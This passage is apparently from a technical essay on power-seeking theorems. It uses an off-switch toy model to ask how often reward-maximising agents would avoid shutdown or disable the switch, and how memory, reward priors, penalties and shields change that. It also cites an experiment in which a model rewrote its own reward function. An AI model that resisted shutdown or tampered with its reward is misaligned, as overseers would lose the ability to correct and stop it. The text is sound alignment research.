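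Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will have left the first room within 1,000 steps if its reward depends only on the final screen. Some final screens are possible only if the agent has left, while the rest are possible for an agent that stayed. If every screen can have its own reward, an agent that maximises reward is retargetable from the second group to the first in $n$ ways, where $n$ is the size of the first group divided by the size of the second, rounded down. They don't calculate $n$, but they argue that it is large because leaving gives access to more rooms, scores and inventories.

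The inventory adds to the number of different screens even when the agent returns to where it started. The first room has no sword, so a screen showing that room with a sword in the inventory proves that the agent has been elsewhere. If the display shows whether the agent has each of four kinds of item, a single position in a room can produce up to 16 different screens.

However, the final screen does not always show whether the agent left. An agent that left, came back empty-handed and waited could end on the same screen as one that only opened the door. The off-switch example has the same ambiguity when $b_1$ does not show who disabled the switch. Turner and Tadepalli get around this by noting that the probability that the agent left is at least the probability that its final screen proves it did.

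The majority shrinks if the reward has fewer adjustable parts. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the items in the inventory, with one positive weight for each kind. There are as many screens as before, but only four weights to permute. A key is the only item available in the first room, so the useful permutations swap its weight with that of a sword, a torch or an amulet. Turner and Tadepalli prove a majority of at least three to one for leaving. Recording more facts in the state can therefore greatly increase the number of outcomes without strengthening the tendency much, if the reward function cannot value those outcomes separately.

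What an algorithm can learn also limits how retargetable it is. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never obtained the first key, so no choice of weights could have trained it to leave the room. Turner and Tadepalli expect retargetability to increase as algorithms get better at exploring, and give Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, as an example. Their argument is semi-formal, and they don't prove a theorem about these algorithms.

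### Swaps with a violation flag

With the violation flag, the off-switch example has 11 outcomes: shutdown, two in room A, and eight in room B. If each outcome can have any reward, ten swaps redirect an average-reward agent away from shutdown. Theorem 3.6 then guarantees a majority of at least ten to one in every orbit, compared with six to one without the flag.

Now suppose the designer fixes the reward at −1 for the four outcomes where the agent disabled the switch itself, and all other rewards lie between 0 and 1. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and $(b_1,1)$, one of these four violations, would give shutdown −1 and $(b_1,1)$ a reward between 0 and 1. That reward function is outside $\Theta$, so the swap fails the second requirement, as do the other three swaps that involve a violation. Six swaps remain, two with outcomes in room A and four with outcomes the agent reaches by delegating.

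The guaranteed majority for avoiding shutdown is therefore six to one, the same as before the designer added the flag. When the seven free rewards all differ, the orbit inside $\Theta$ has 5,040 members, and shutdown is best for exactly 720 of them. No member makes disabling the switch optimal, but this depends on the agent preferring more reward to less. The utility minimisers that Proposition A.11 covers would always disable the switch.

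If the permutations act on augmented outcomes, requiring rewards to ignore the memory restricts the swaps even more. A reward function that ignores the memory must give $(b_1,0)$ and $(b_1,1)$ the same value. If all the base rewards differ, shutdown's reward appears only once on the list of 11, so it cannot be assigned to both outcomes, and shutdown can swap only with $a_1$ or $a_2$. Permuting the seven base rewards first and then copying them onto the product restores all six swaps.

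| Rewards allowed on the 11 outcomes | What the swaps permute | Swaps away from shutdown | Guaranteed share of each orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 11 outcomes | 10 | 10/11 |
| Violations fixed at −1 | 11 outcomes | 6 | 6/7 |
| Same with flag on or off | 11 outcomes | 2 | 2/3 |
| Same with flag on or off | 7 base outcomes | 6 | 6/7 |

The last column gives the share for which avoiding shutdown rates at least as highly as shutting down. These counts apply Theorem 3.6 directly. They depend heavily on which rewards belong in $\Theta$, which the theorem does not specify.

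An agent's experience can also remove swaps. If the agent never tries "disable" during training, the rewards of the four violating outcomes don't affect what it learns. Moving a high reward onto one of them then leaves the agent choosing among the other seven, so the swap fails the first requirement. This again leaves six swaps, although nobody fixed any rewards.

Permuting a reward function that gives every outcome the same value leaves it unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a procedure that favours $Y$ under such a function cannot be retargetable from $Y$ to $X$ on any class that includes that function. They exclude all-zero weights from their analysis of the game because an agent without a reward signal tends to stay in the first room. Adding memory doesn't change this, because a constant function is still constant when copied onto more outcomes. For the same reason, an off-switch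 agent that always stops when indifferent would not be retargetable from stopping to continuing on a class that includes a constant function.

### Outcomes and actions

Retargetability over outcomes and retargetability over actions can lead to opposite tendencies. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent starts with five actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that it will die unless it picks "down" and descends a ladder. An agent that picks its first action by comparing a separate reward for each action is retargetable from "down" to any of the other four, so for most reward functions it picks one of those and dies. An agent that picks a final outcome tends to go down, because it can reach more outcomes if it survives. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning, but also less useful in practice.

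In the off-switch example, likewise, "disable" loses its advantage over "comply" if the agent compares only its four initial actions.

This difference disappears when the outcome includes the complete action history. Turner's tie relies on exchanging branches, and the same exchange makes the procedure simply retargetable in both directions between any two first actions, so Proposition 3.4 gives two opposite inequalities. An agent that chooses among outcomes then has no tendencies beyond those of an agent that chooses among actions.

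That tie assumes that the procedure can respond to the value of any history. Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability for a simple learner that has five actions and 100 trials. It explores a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise repeats the best one so far. The probability that it learns the best action is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{4}\right)^{100}$$

or about 92% when $\epsilon=0.1$.

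In a long task, a learner that treats every complete history as a separate option can try only a tiny fraction of them. With four actions and 50 steps there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ histories, and a billion episodes would cover fewer than one in $10^{20}$. Moving the highest utility to an untried history does not change what this learner does, so nearly all the swaps fail to retarget it. A learner that generalises between similar histories might respond to more of the swaps, but its assumptions about similarity would also affect which histories it tends to choose.

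### Goals that fit the training

Training also narrows which goals an agent is likely to have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply Theorem 3.6 to the goals that training leaves open. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the agent acts optimally in every state it visited during training. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. If someone moves the coin, the two goals require different actions.

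Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. They assume that rewards are nonnegative and that shutdown pays its reward only once, unlike the terminal states in Turner and colleagues' model, which pay at every step. The agent can instead go to a recurrent state $x$, meaning one that some policy revisits with probability 1. The expected discounted number of visits, counting from the first step after the new state, is

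$$V_x(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}[s_t=x]\right]$$

and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose $V_x(\gamma)>1$ and shutdown is strictly best. Going to $x$ and revisiting it would earn at least $V_x(\gamma)R(x)$, apart from a common factor of $\gamma$, so

$$R(\varnothing)>V_x(\gamma)\,R(x)\geq R(x)$$

When the two rewards are swapped, revisiting $x$ earns at least $V_x(\gamma)R(\varnothing)$, which is more than $R(\varnothing)$, while shutdown earns only $R(x)$. The agent therefore avoids shutdown. If $n$ recurrent states have a visit count above 1, there are $n$ such swaps, and avoiding shutdown ranks at least as high as shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit in the training-compatible set.

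For an agent that trained elsewhere and faces the off-switch example for the first time, all six terminal states in rooms A and B are recurrent. The agent can reach each of them in two steps and stay, so each has a visit count of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma>1/2$, this count exceeds 1 and the guaranteed share is 6/7. With a violation flag and unrestricted nonnegative rewards, the share is 10/11.

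The published theorem assumes that the agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that swapping rewards outside the training data always leaves a goal in the training-compatible set. This conclusion needs another condition, because the agent may have been able to enter the new region during training and chosen not to. Suppose it always complied and settled in $a_1$, where it gets a reward of 1 per step, and that a second off switch has replaced $b_4$ in room B. Shutdown there gives a reward of 5 once, and all other rewards are 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, complying is worth 8.1 at the start, while disabling the first switch and then shutting down is worth 4.05. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and $b_1$ makes disabling worth 40.5, because the agent can then collect 5 per step in $b_1$. An agent with that goal would not have complied in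 training, so the goal is outside the training-compatible set.

This problem does not arise if no action available in training leads to the new region. Even then, the theorem counts goals and does not by itself establish which one training will produce, so Thorstad's objection that the agent might not easily have had the permuted goals still applies. Krakovna and Kramar avoid it by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list this as a simplifying assumption, as they do the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

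### When no state recurs

Complete histories satisfy the reachability assumption by definition. Each history contains all its earlier stages, so an agent that reached a continuation of a history in training must have passed through that history. If a history is new, so are all its continuations.

Adding history to the state does not remove the concern about options the agent passed up in training. When deployment starts from the same state as training, every new history branches off from one the agent has already visited. If deployment starts from a different state, training and deployment have no histories in common.

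The assumption about recurrent states becomes impossible to satisfy when the state is a growing history. Each history can occur only once, so its expected discounted visit count never exceeds 1. No history therefore qualifies for Krakovna and Kramar's swap, so $n=0$ and the theorem gives no guarantee.

That does not show that the agent will accept shutdown. In a deterministic environment with a fixed horizon, a different swap gives a weaker guarantee. If shutdown ends the record and is strictly better than any alternative, its reward must exceed that of every history the agent could reach in one step by doing something else. Swapping its reward with one of those gives the agent the larger reward on its first step if it avoids shutdown, and later rewards cannot reduce the total because they are nonnegative. The off-switch example has three such swaps, one each for "comply", "disable" and "delegate".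 Provided these swaps stay in the permitted class, avoiding shutdown is at least as good as accepting it for at least 3/4 of each orbit, at every discount rate. This follows from the definitions and Theorem 3.6, and does not require any state to recur.

Histories can recur again if the record stops growing after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent stays forever in the two-step history it has produced, and shutdown still ends the record immediately. The off-switch example then has 12 recurrent histories. For $\gamma>1/2$, Krakovna and Kramar's swap works with all 12, and the guaranteed share is 12/13.

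### What a finite memory preserves

With finite memory, there are finitely many augmented states, so an agent that avoids shutdown forever must eventually repeat one. In a deterministic environment, it can then repeat the same loop indefinitely, which makes the states in that loop recurrent. The discounted visit count of such a state exceeds 1 when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

How close depends on the memory. A violation flag stops changing once the agent has settled down, so the threshold in the off-switch example stays at 1/2. Suppose the memory is instead a clock that cycles through $m$ states. An agent that stays in $b_1$ comes back to the same augmented state only every $m$ steps. The state in which it first arrives has the visit count

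$$V(\gamma)=\gamma+\gamma^{1+m}+\gamma^{1+2m}+\cdots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^m}$$

This exceeds 1 when $\gamma+\gamma^m>1$. The threshold for $\gamma$ is about 0.62 for a clock with two states and 0.97 for one with 100. It approaches 1 as the number of states $m$ grows. A clock that never repeats has no threshold below 1, and neither do complete histories.

A permanent flag can also satisfy the reachability assumption where the base environment does not. Suppose an agent could disable the switch and then walk back into rooms it knew from training. If it never disabled a switch in training, every augmented state it reaches afterwards is new, including those rooms, because the flag stays on. The states in which it can settle still recur. To apply Krakovna and Kramar's theorem there, one would still have to check that the swaps do not make disabling the switch look better than what the agent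 did in training.

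## Choosing a distribution of rewards over the enlarged states

Turner and colleagues count over orbits so that they don't have to assume which goals are likely. Adding memory to the state brings that question back, because someone still has to decide which reward values can be swapped. In the off-switch example with the violation flag added, the agent has the same options however rewards are assigned, but the probability that room B is the best place to end up is 4/7 if rewards don't depend on the flag and 8/11 if each of the 11 outcomes gets its own independent reward.

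The probabilities in this section follow from the definitions if the agent maximises average reward and, where the exact distribution matters, rewards are uniform on $[0,1]$.

### Five ways to draw a reward

Drawing an independent reward for every augmented state gives room B an advantage unrelated to its contents, even though this choice seems to assume the least. An agent can reach $b_1$ with the flag on or off, so it can pick the version with the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, while the single draw for $a_1$, which has only one version, averages 1/2. The states $b_2$, $b_3$ and $b_4$ also have two versions each, so room B has eight chances out of 11 of containing the highest reward.

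Rewards that ignore the memory remove this advantage, and by the neutrality result room B is back at 4/7. They also give probability zero to every goal that depends on who disabled the switch. A mixture avoids both extremes. Someone who is 90% confident that the agent's goal ignores the flag, and otherwise assumes independent rewards, would put room B at

$$0.9\cdot\frac{4}{7}+0.1\cdot\frac{8}{11}\approx 0.587.$$

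Optimality probabilities always average in this way, so giving weight $\epsilon$ to rewards that use the memory changes them by at most $\epsilon$.

A designer with a particular prohibition in mind might start from a base reward and subtract a weight for the violation:

$$\tilde R(s,u)=R(s)-w\,u$$

Here $u$ is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise. With any positive $w$, disabling the switch is never optimal, because delegating leads to the same states without the penalty. Room B remains best with probability 4/7. If $w$ is instead uniform on $[-1,1]$, so that violations may be either penalized or rewarded, that probability rises to about 0.75, higher than with independent rewards. This is because $w$ is negative half the time, which gives the agent a bonus for disabling the switch that it can collect only in room B.

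Both of these choices are special cases of linear rewards on features, $\tilde R(x)=\boldsymbol\alpha^{\top}\mathbf{f}(x)$, where the vector $\mathbf{f}(x)$ lists chosen features of outcome $x$ and $\boldsymbol\alpha$ holds one coefficient for each. Turner used feature-based rewards because real objectives have far fewer parameters than there are states. Pac-Man, for example, gives points for eating dots rather than assigning a separate reward to each of a trillion screens. For the off switch, a coarse set of features might be the four labels "off", "room A", "room B by disabling" and "room B by delegating". With independent coefficients, each label is best with probability 1/4.

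Coarser features can strengthen a tendency as well as weaken it. In one of Turner's small gridworlds, going left leads to two terminal states, both marked with a triangle, and going right leads to three, marked with circles and stars. Turner's theorems on raw states guarantee only that at least half of each orbit favours going right. If the reward can depend only on the shape, the guarantee rises to two thirds, because going right leads to two shapes and going left leads to only one.

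The remaining choice is a prior that favours simple rewards. ofer, the commenter who argued with Turner about action logs, proposed weighting each reward function by how likely people are to meet an AI that pursues it, with more weight on those with short descriptions. In a toy version, each reward function gives 1 when a single condition holds and 0 otherwise. The condition is either being in one particular terminal state or having the flag on, which makes eight equally short descriptions. Disabling is optimal for five of them and delegating for four.

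| Rewards on the 11 outcomes | "Disable" optimal | "Delegate" optimal | Room B best | Room B best, with an idle bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4/11 | 4/11 | 8/11 | 8/13 |
| Ignoring the memory | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| 90/10 mixture of ignoring and independent | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.587 | 0.576 |
| Base reward minus a positive weight | 0 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Four labels | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
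| One simple condition | 5/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 5/9 |

### An idle memory bit

The last column of the table adds a bit that records something irrelevant. The bit turns on if the agent presses "stop" after settling in room A, where the button does nothing, and then stays on. Each of $a_1$ and $a_2$ now has two versions, and the agent can choose between them.

With independent rewards, room B's probability falls from 8/11 to 8/13. The effect is larger without the violation flag, where the idle bit lowers room B's probability from 4/7 to 4/9 and raises room A's from 2/7 to 4/9, so a useless button press removes the tendency to prefer the larger room. If the bit instead responds to the button in every terminal state, including shutdown, the number of outcomes doubles throughout and the probabilities stay the same. But the POWER of shutdown still rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 1,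 because an agent that is switched off can now choose between two shutdown states.

The violation weight passes the test only because the designer attached it only to the flag. An analyst who could not tell relevant bits from irrelevant ones might also draw a weight for the idle bit. In the environment without the flag, drawing that weight uniformly from $[-1,1]$ would raise room A's probability from 2/7 to about 0.54. The four labels also pass only because whoever chose them left out the idle bit.

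A simplicity prior does not solve the problem either. "The idle bit is on" is as short a description as "the flag is on", so the toy prior treats them alike. ofer expected a simplicity prior to keep an action log from mattering, because a log is a tiny part of a complicated world and few of the rewards that depend on it have short descriptions. Turner doubted this because many simple rewards refer to past actions. It takes one line to reward an agent whose log begins with a given sequence. Turner challenged ofer to write a reward on the states of Pac-Man that makes an optimal player begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Such rewards exist, but they are harder to specify than rewards on a log. Turner seems right, at least for small memories. A simplicity prior reduces the weight of rewards that depend on a long log in complicated ways, but it does little about rewards that depend on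 one bit.

A sound distribution must be unaffected by an idle bit that exists only in an analyst's notation. The agent cannot respond to such a bit, so adding it should not change predictions about the agent's behavior. The requirement is less clear if the agent's sensors report the bit, because training could make the bit part of the agent's goal even if the designers thought it irrelevant. Similarly, an agent trained on CoinRun may learn to seek the end of the level instead of the coin.

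This is awkward for arguments from ignorance. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney uses a symmetric distribution of utilities to express that we know nothing about an agent's final goals. But a symmetric distribution over seven outcomes differs from one over 11, and knowing nothing does not help us choose between them. This is an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule of giving equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to rank. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who has studied what an AI with randomly drawn desires would tend to do, answered a similar objection by saying that the distribution was the most natural one available and asking critics to name a better one. That request is fair but hard to meet, because each row of the table in the off-switch example is natural for somebody.

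One option is to merge memory states that leave the agent able to do the same things afterwards, and then draw independent rewards for whatever remains. This removes the violation flag along with the idle bit, since room B works the same way with the flag on or off. That leaves seven outcomes, and no reward over them can express the prohibition. Haskell's merging rule does better because it also takes preferences into account. Under a permanent penalty for violations, it keeps the flag and drops the idle bit. But the rule needs the preferences as an input, so it can't be used to decide which preferences to consider. And if the trained agent turns out to care about the idle bit, the merged model can't represent that.

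### When features respect a swap

The power-seeking theorems permute states, while a feature-based reward has only its coefficients to permute. Turner gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to the features. Let $\phi$ be a permutation of outcomes and $\sigma$ a permutation of features. It is enough that

$$\mathbf{f}(\phi(x))=\sigma\,\mathbf{f}(x)$$

for every outcome $x$ in the set that $\phi$ copies. In words, permuting the states and then extracting the features must give the same result as extracting the features and then permuting them. When this holds, the usual counting argument works on the coefficients.

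Suppose the features are one indicator for each of the seven base terminal states, plus the violation flag. To compare complying with delegating, we swap $a_1$ with $(b_1,0)$ and $a_2$ with $(b_2,0)$. Each of these outcomes has a single 1 in its feature vector, so swapping the matching indicators satisfies the condition.

To compare complying with disabling, the swap has to send $a_1$ to $(b_1,1)$. The feature vector of $a_1$ has one 1, while that of $(b_1,1)$ has two, one for the state and one for the flag. No permutation of features turns one vector into the other, so the condition fails, and so does the guarantee. If every coefficient is −1, complying can yield at most −1 and disabling at most −2. Permuting equal coefficients changes nothing, so complying is better throughout the orbit. If every coefficient is +1, disabling is better throughout the orbit. Turner found the same obstacle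 in a gridworld whose features are coordinates, where one path leads to negative coordinates and the other to positive ones. An agent with only negative coefficients will always take the path to the negative coordinates.

We can instead record the same fact with two labels, "kept the rule" and "broke the rule", exactly one of which is 1. Every outcome then has two 1s. Swapping the two labels, along with the indicators of $a_1$ and $b_1$ and of $a_2$ and $b_2$, puts a copy of the complying outcomes among the disabling ones, so disabling tends to beat complying. Both ways of recording the fact can express exactly the same preferences, because only the difference between the two labels' coefficients matters, but they group those preferences into orbits differently. With two labels, the orbit of a penalty for breaking the rule always contains an equal bonus for breaking it.

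Unrestricted permutation has a similar but less tidy effect with a single flag feature. Give the seven base states different positive coefficients and the flag a coefficient of −1. Permuting all eight leaves the −1 on the flag in only one eighth of the orbit. In the other seven eighths, the flag has a positive coefficient and disabling beats delegating. This is not evidence that agents prefer violating rules. Turner's general theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the permuted objective also be plausible. If designers only ever penalise violations, the −1 must stay on the flag and only the seven base coefficients can be permuted. Room B then still tends to beat room A.

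The condition also explains why the tie over action histories, where each first action was optimal with probability 1/4, disappears when rewards depend only on the final state. That tie relied on exchanging, for example, every history that begins with "stop" for the matching history that begins with "comply". The histories that begin with "stop" all end in shutdown, while their partners end in $a_1$ or $a_2$. To make the same exchange on final states, a permutation would have to send shutdown to both $a_1$ and $a_2$, which is impossible.

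Turner also worked through what plausible coefficients imply in richer settings. Suppose a designer trains an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II on a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the coefficients are zero, the agent learns nothing and soon loses. If they are all negative, it learns to throw its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. If at least one is positive, a competent agent gathers that resource and stays alive to keep it. The example shows that the sign of the coefficients can matter more than the number of states, though Turner admits that nobody needs a theorem to see how these agents would behave.

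### Who decides what counts as a state

ofer took the example of the unread blog, which makes POWER equal everywhere once it is part of the state, as a sign that the theory needs a well-chosen reward distribution. Otherwise POWER depends on arbitrary choices in the design of the model.

Turner once agreed, but argues against this view in *MDPs are not subjective*, an essay that also appeared as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Its example is Pac-Man, where being caught by the red ghost leads to a single game-over state that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid. The essay considers modeling that state as "5 googolplex" different ones (a googolplex is $10^{10^{100}}$). Turner accepts that if rewards could tell all those states apart, optimal players would tend to die immediately, but replies that the claim that there are so many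 states is verifiably false. The agent's designer chooses how its inputs and outputs are encoded, and those encodings, together with how the world works, determine the MDP.

The concession about dying needs a qualification, because a huge number of indistinct deaths can make dying either more or less attractive, depending on whether the agent can choose among them. In the off-switch example, shutdown is best with probability 1/7. Suppose we split shutdown into $N$ states. If the agent can choose among them, the probability becomes $N/(N+6)$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. If chance picks the state, shutdown is worth the average of $N$ draws, which approaches 1/2. In the limit, shutdown is then best only when all six other terminal states are worth less than 1/2, which has probability 1/64.

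Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, agreed that the encodings determine the MDP but replied that choosing the architecture is itself a modelling decision. One could give a Pac-Man agent only three states: the start, the red ghost, and surviving from then on. Avoiding the ghost would then no longer count as seeking power. But Shimi thought sensible encodings would probably resemble one another and give similar predictions, because an agent with three states would play badly and one that tracked an unread blog would be needlessly complicated.

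Turner answered that the encoding does not have to be unique, and laid out a procedure in four steps:

1. Consider the underlying environment.
2. Consider the encodings that people might give the agent.
3. For each encoding, fix a distribution over the rewards they would assign.
4. See what the theory predicts.

Turner found it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim it.

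Under this procedure, the 90/10 mixture in the off-switch example could also describe an observer who thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent does not see the flag and a 10% chance that it does and has independent rewards. But the two encodings differ by about 0.16 in how often room B is best, and an encoding that includes the idle bit instead of the flag makes the two rooms equal. Turner's conjecture doesn't hold here if rewards are independent under every encoding.

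Turner is right that a real agent's inputs are a matter of fact. Those inputs determine which rewards are possible, but not how probable each one is. Giving an agent the flag as an input does not make it likely to value $(b_1,0)$ and $(b_1,1)$ independently. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third step, where ofer originally placed it.

### Dreamland and permuted goals

Thorstad's Dreamland is a network of harmless states that replaces shutdown, and it is an idle memory built out of physical states. One reply is that sophisticated agents would value all the dream states equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but objects that accepting it means abandoning the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

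Feature-based rewards partly solve the problem. If all the dream states share one feature, "asleep", and the six terminal states in rooms A and B each have a feature of their own, Dreamland counts once however large it is. Its probability of being best is 1/7, the same as for shutdown. A defender can therefore accept that agents value similar states alike and still use a counting argument, as long as it counts features. But the defender must then argue that the outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways the agent cares about. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) predicts that defenders will lose most of their results in any such discussion of how agents evaluate states. That prediction is too pessimistic where Turner's condition on features holds, but fair elsewhere.

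Thorstad's other objection is to permutation itself. An agent acts on the values it has, and permuted versions of those values do not influence it. The 2024 paper argues that a claim about most permutations is irrelevant if it is about how one agent behaves, because the agent's beliefs already include its uncertainty about its reward. If the claim is instead about what designers or environments could easily have produced, it needs evidence that the model does not contain.

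The 2026 paper argues this with the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If someone values the two outcomes at 1 and −100, swapping the values would make robbery the better option, but that person could not easily have had the swapped values. The same is true if we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, although 18 of the 24 permutations now favour a crime. If an idle bit split each crime into two versions, there would be six criminal outcomes and one innocent one. With seven different values, a crime would then come out best in 6/7 of the permutations, but nobody would be any more likely to commit one.

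Tarsney defends the symmetric distribution as a description of an observer's uncertainty, not of how an agent's values could have varied. On this view, a default tendency to seek power matters only if it is also hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed it. Tarsney is unsure whether this further premise is true. Another defense, from Krakovna and Kramar, is to restrict the permutations to goals that training leaves open. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Thorstad answers that the conjecture goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

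The strength of the objection depends on which values the permutation exchanges. Turning a penalty for disabling the switch into a bonus would take a serious mistake by the designer or a serious failure of training, so orbits that include such swaps are weak evidence about real agents. Exchanging the values of $a_1$ and $b_3$ may only require giving the agent a different job, and such modest permutations are enough to keep room B ahead at 4/7. Thorstad could still reply that if the outcomes in room B involve grievous harm to people, exchanging their values with those of harmless outcomes is not modest.

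### Reward functions are not learned goals

All these distributions are over reward functions, which the work on feature-based rewards treated as specifying goals. Turner later added a warning to that work against treating a reward function as the goal of the system it trains. In the most common reinforcement learning methods, the reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, somewhat like a learning rate. It reinforces the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour, which need not include any representation of the reward.

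For the violation flag, this means a penalty of $w$ in the training code does not give the agent a utility function containing $-w$. If the agent disables the switch during training, the penalty makes whatever led it to do so less likely. If it never tries, the penalty has no effect on the network, however large $w$ is. Conversely, a reward that ignores the idle bit may train an agent whose behaviour depends on it, if the bit happened to correlate with success during training.

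Turner cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence that trained systems do not mainly pursue reward. The experiment gradually nudged a Claude model towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Since 2022, however, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, because language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen a tendency to seek it.

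Turner also rejects the step from counting functions to predicting what training produces, and calls both power-seeking papers irrelevant counting arguments. One counterexample is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most other sums wrong, yet the trained network learns to add. It would be better to count how many parameter settings lead to each behaviour, but that is much harder.

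The warning does not affect the mathematics of retargetability. Turner notes that Theorem 3.6 does not depend on calling its parameter $\theta$ a utility function. If $\theta$ is the reward used in training, $f(Y\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the trained agent ends up in $Y$, whatever its goals are. A distribution over $w$ then describes which values designers might use in training, and someone would have to train agents with different values of $w$ to find out how often they disable the switch.

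## Encoding a prohibition

A designer can impose a rule by penalizing violations in the training code, removing the forbidden action, ranking compliance above any amount of reward, or tolerating violations up to a certain probability. These four encodings leave the agent with different options, so the power-seeking theorems apply to them differently. Results below without a named source follow from the definitions.

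It helps to remove delegation from the off-switch example first, because while delegating is possible, even a tiny penalty makes the agent delegate instead of disabling the switch itself. Without delegation, the agent can stop, comply or disable the switch, and there are seven possible long-run outcomes. The agent keeps the rule if it ends in shutdown, $a_1$ or $a_2$, and breaks it if it ends in any of $b_1$ to $b_4$. (Being in room B now proves a violation, so the flag is redundant here, but the calculations are the same where it isn't.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, apart from any penalty, don't depend on the flag. With no rule in force, the best outcome is in room B for 4/7 of reward functions under average reward.

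### Removing the action

If the designer removes "disable", three long-run outcomes remain, and the visit distributions are those of a smaller MDP. Turner and colleagues assume that every action is available in every state, which the designer can satisfy by making "disable" do the same thing as "stop". Their theorems then apply in full to the smaller MDP. Under average reward, shutdown is best with probability 1/3 and room A with probability 2/3.

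A shield is a device that blocks or replaces forbidden actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shields on pairs of an environment state and a monitor's memory state, which is how an augmented state is constructed. It also requires a shield to be non-blocking, meaning that at least one action is always permitted, whatever the environment does. Suppose the rule in the off-switch example were that the agent must never settle anywhere with the flag on. Every action in $(B,1)$ breaks that rule, which would leave the shield no action to permit there, so it has to block "disable" one step earlier.

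*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks the unsafe ones simply by hiding them from the agent during training. In one test, an agent on slippery ground has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. The shield keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava, and that distance depends on whether the risk threshold is 0.01 or 0.001.

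When the tolerated risk is zero, removing actions encodes the rule perfectly. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate a published theorem that a shield that removes actions this way makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. They also note that in a world with chance events, the shield may block most actions, because it blocks any action that could ever lead to a bad state, however unlikely that is.

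### Paying once or paying for good

A penalty removes nothing. All seven outcomes stay available, with the same visit distributions, and only their values change.

Suppose the agent pays a penalty $p$ once, when it disables the switch. The most it can gain afterwards is a reward of 1 at every later step instead of 0, which is worth

$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

so $p$ must exceed $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to rule out every later gain. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is 99, and at $\gamma=0.999$ it is 999. A smaller penalty fails for a reward function that gives 1 at the entrance to room B and in $b_1$, and 0 elsewhere. Under average reward no finite one-time penalty matters, and room B stays best for 4/7 of reward functions.

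Now attach the penalty to the flag instead, so that the agent loses $w$ at every step while the flag is on. If $\tilde f(s,u)$ is the discounted time a policy spends in $(s,u)$, its value is

$$\sum_{s,u}\tilde f(s,u)\,R(s)\;-\;w\sum_{s}\tilde f(s,1)$$

Because the loss now lasts exactly as long as the gain, any $w$ above 1 is enough at every discount rate and under average reward.

A smaller $w$ still deters most agents. Under average reward with independent uniform rewards, an agent disables the switch if the best of the four draws in room B beats the best of the other three by more than $w$, which has probability

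$$\int_w^1 4m^3(m-w)^3\,dm$$

This is 4/7 at $w=0$, about 0.05 at $w=1/2$, and 0 at $w=1$.

The lasting penalty also defeats the swap of rooms A and B behind the theorems. If the penalty stays on the flag, the rewards that the swap moves into room B arrive with $w$ subtracted, and disabling may no longer win. Comparisons among the outcomes that keep the rule are unaffected. (The theorems hold as before if the permutations can move the penalty as well.)

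Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general threshold theorem for deterministic systems in which failure ends everything. If an agent that can no longer avoid failure always fails within $T_f$ steps, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and so does any larger one. With rewards between 0 and 1, their formula for a sufficient penalty gives at most

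$$p^\star=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right]$$

For $T_f=10$ this is about 12.7 at $\gamma=0.99$, but 4,095 at $\gamma=0.5$, because a short-sighted agent heavily discounts a penalty that arrives ten steps later. In the off-switch example, by contrast, the patient agent needs a large penalty, because the penalty comes at once and the gains come later. Massiani and colleagues mention that the threshold rises when an agent can keep collecting reward after failing, as it can in room B.

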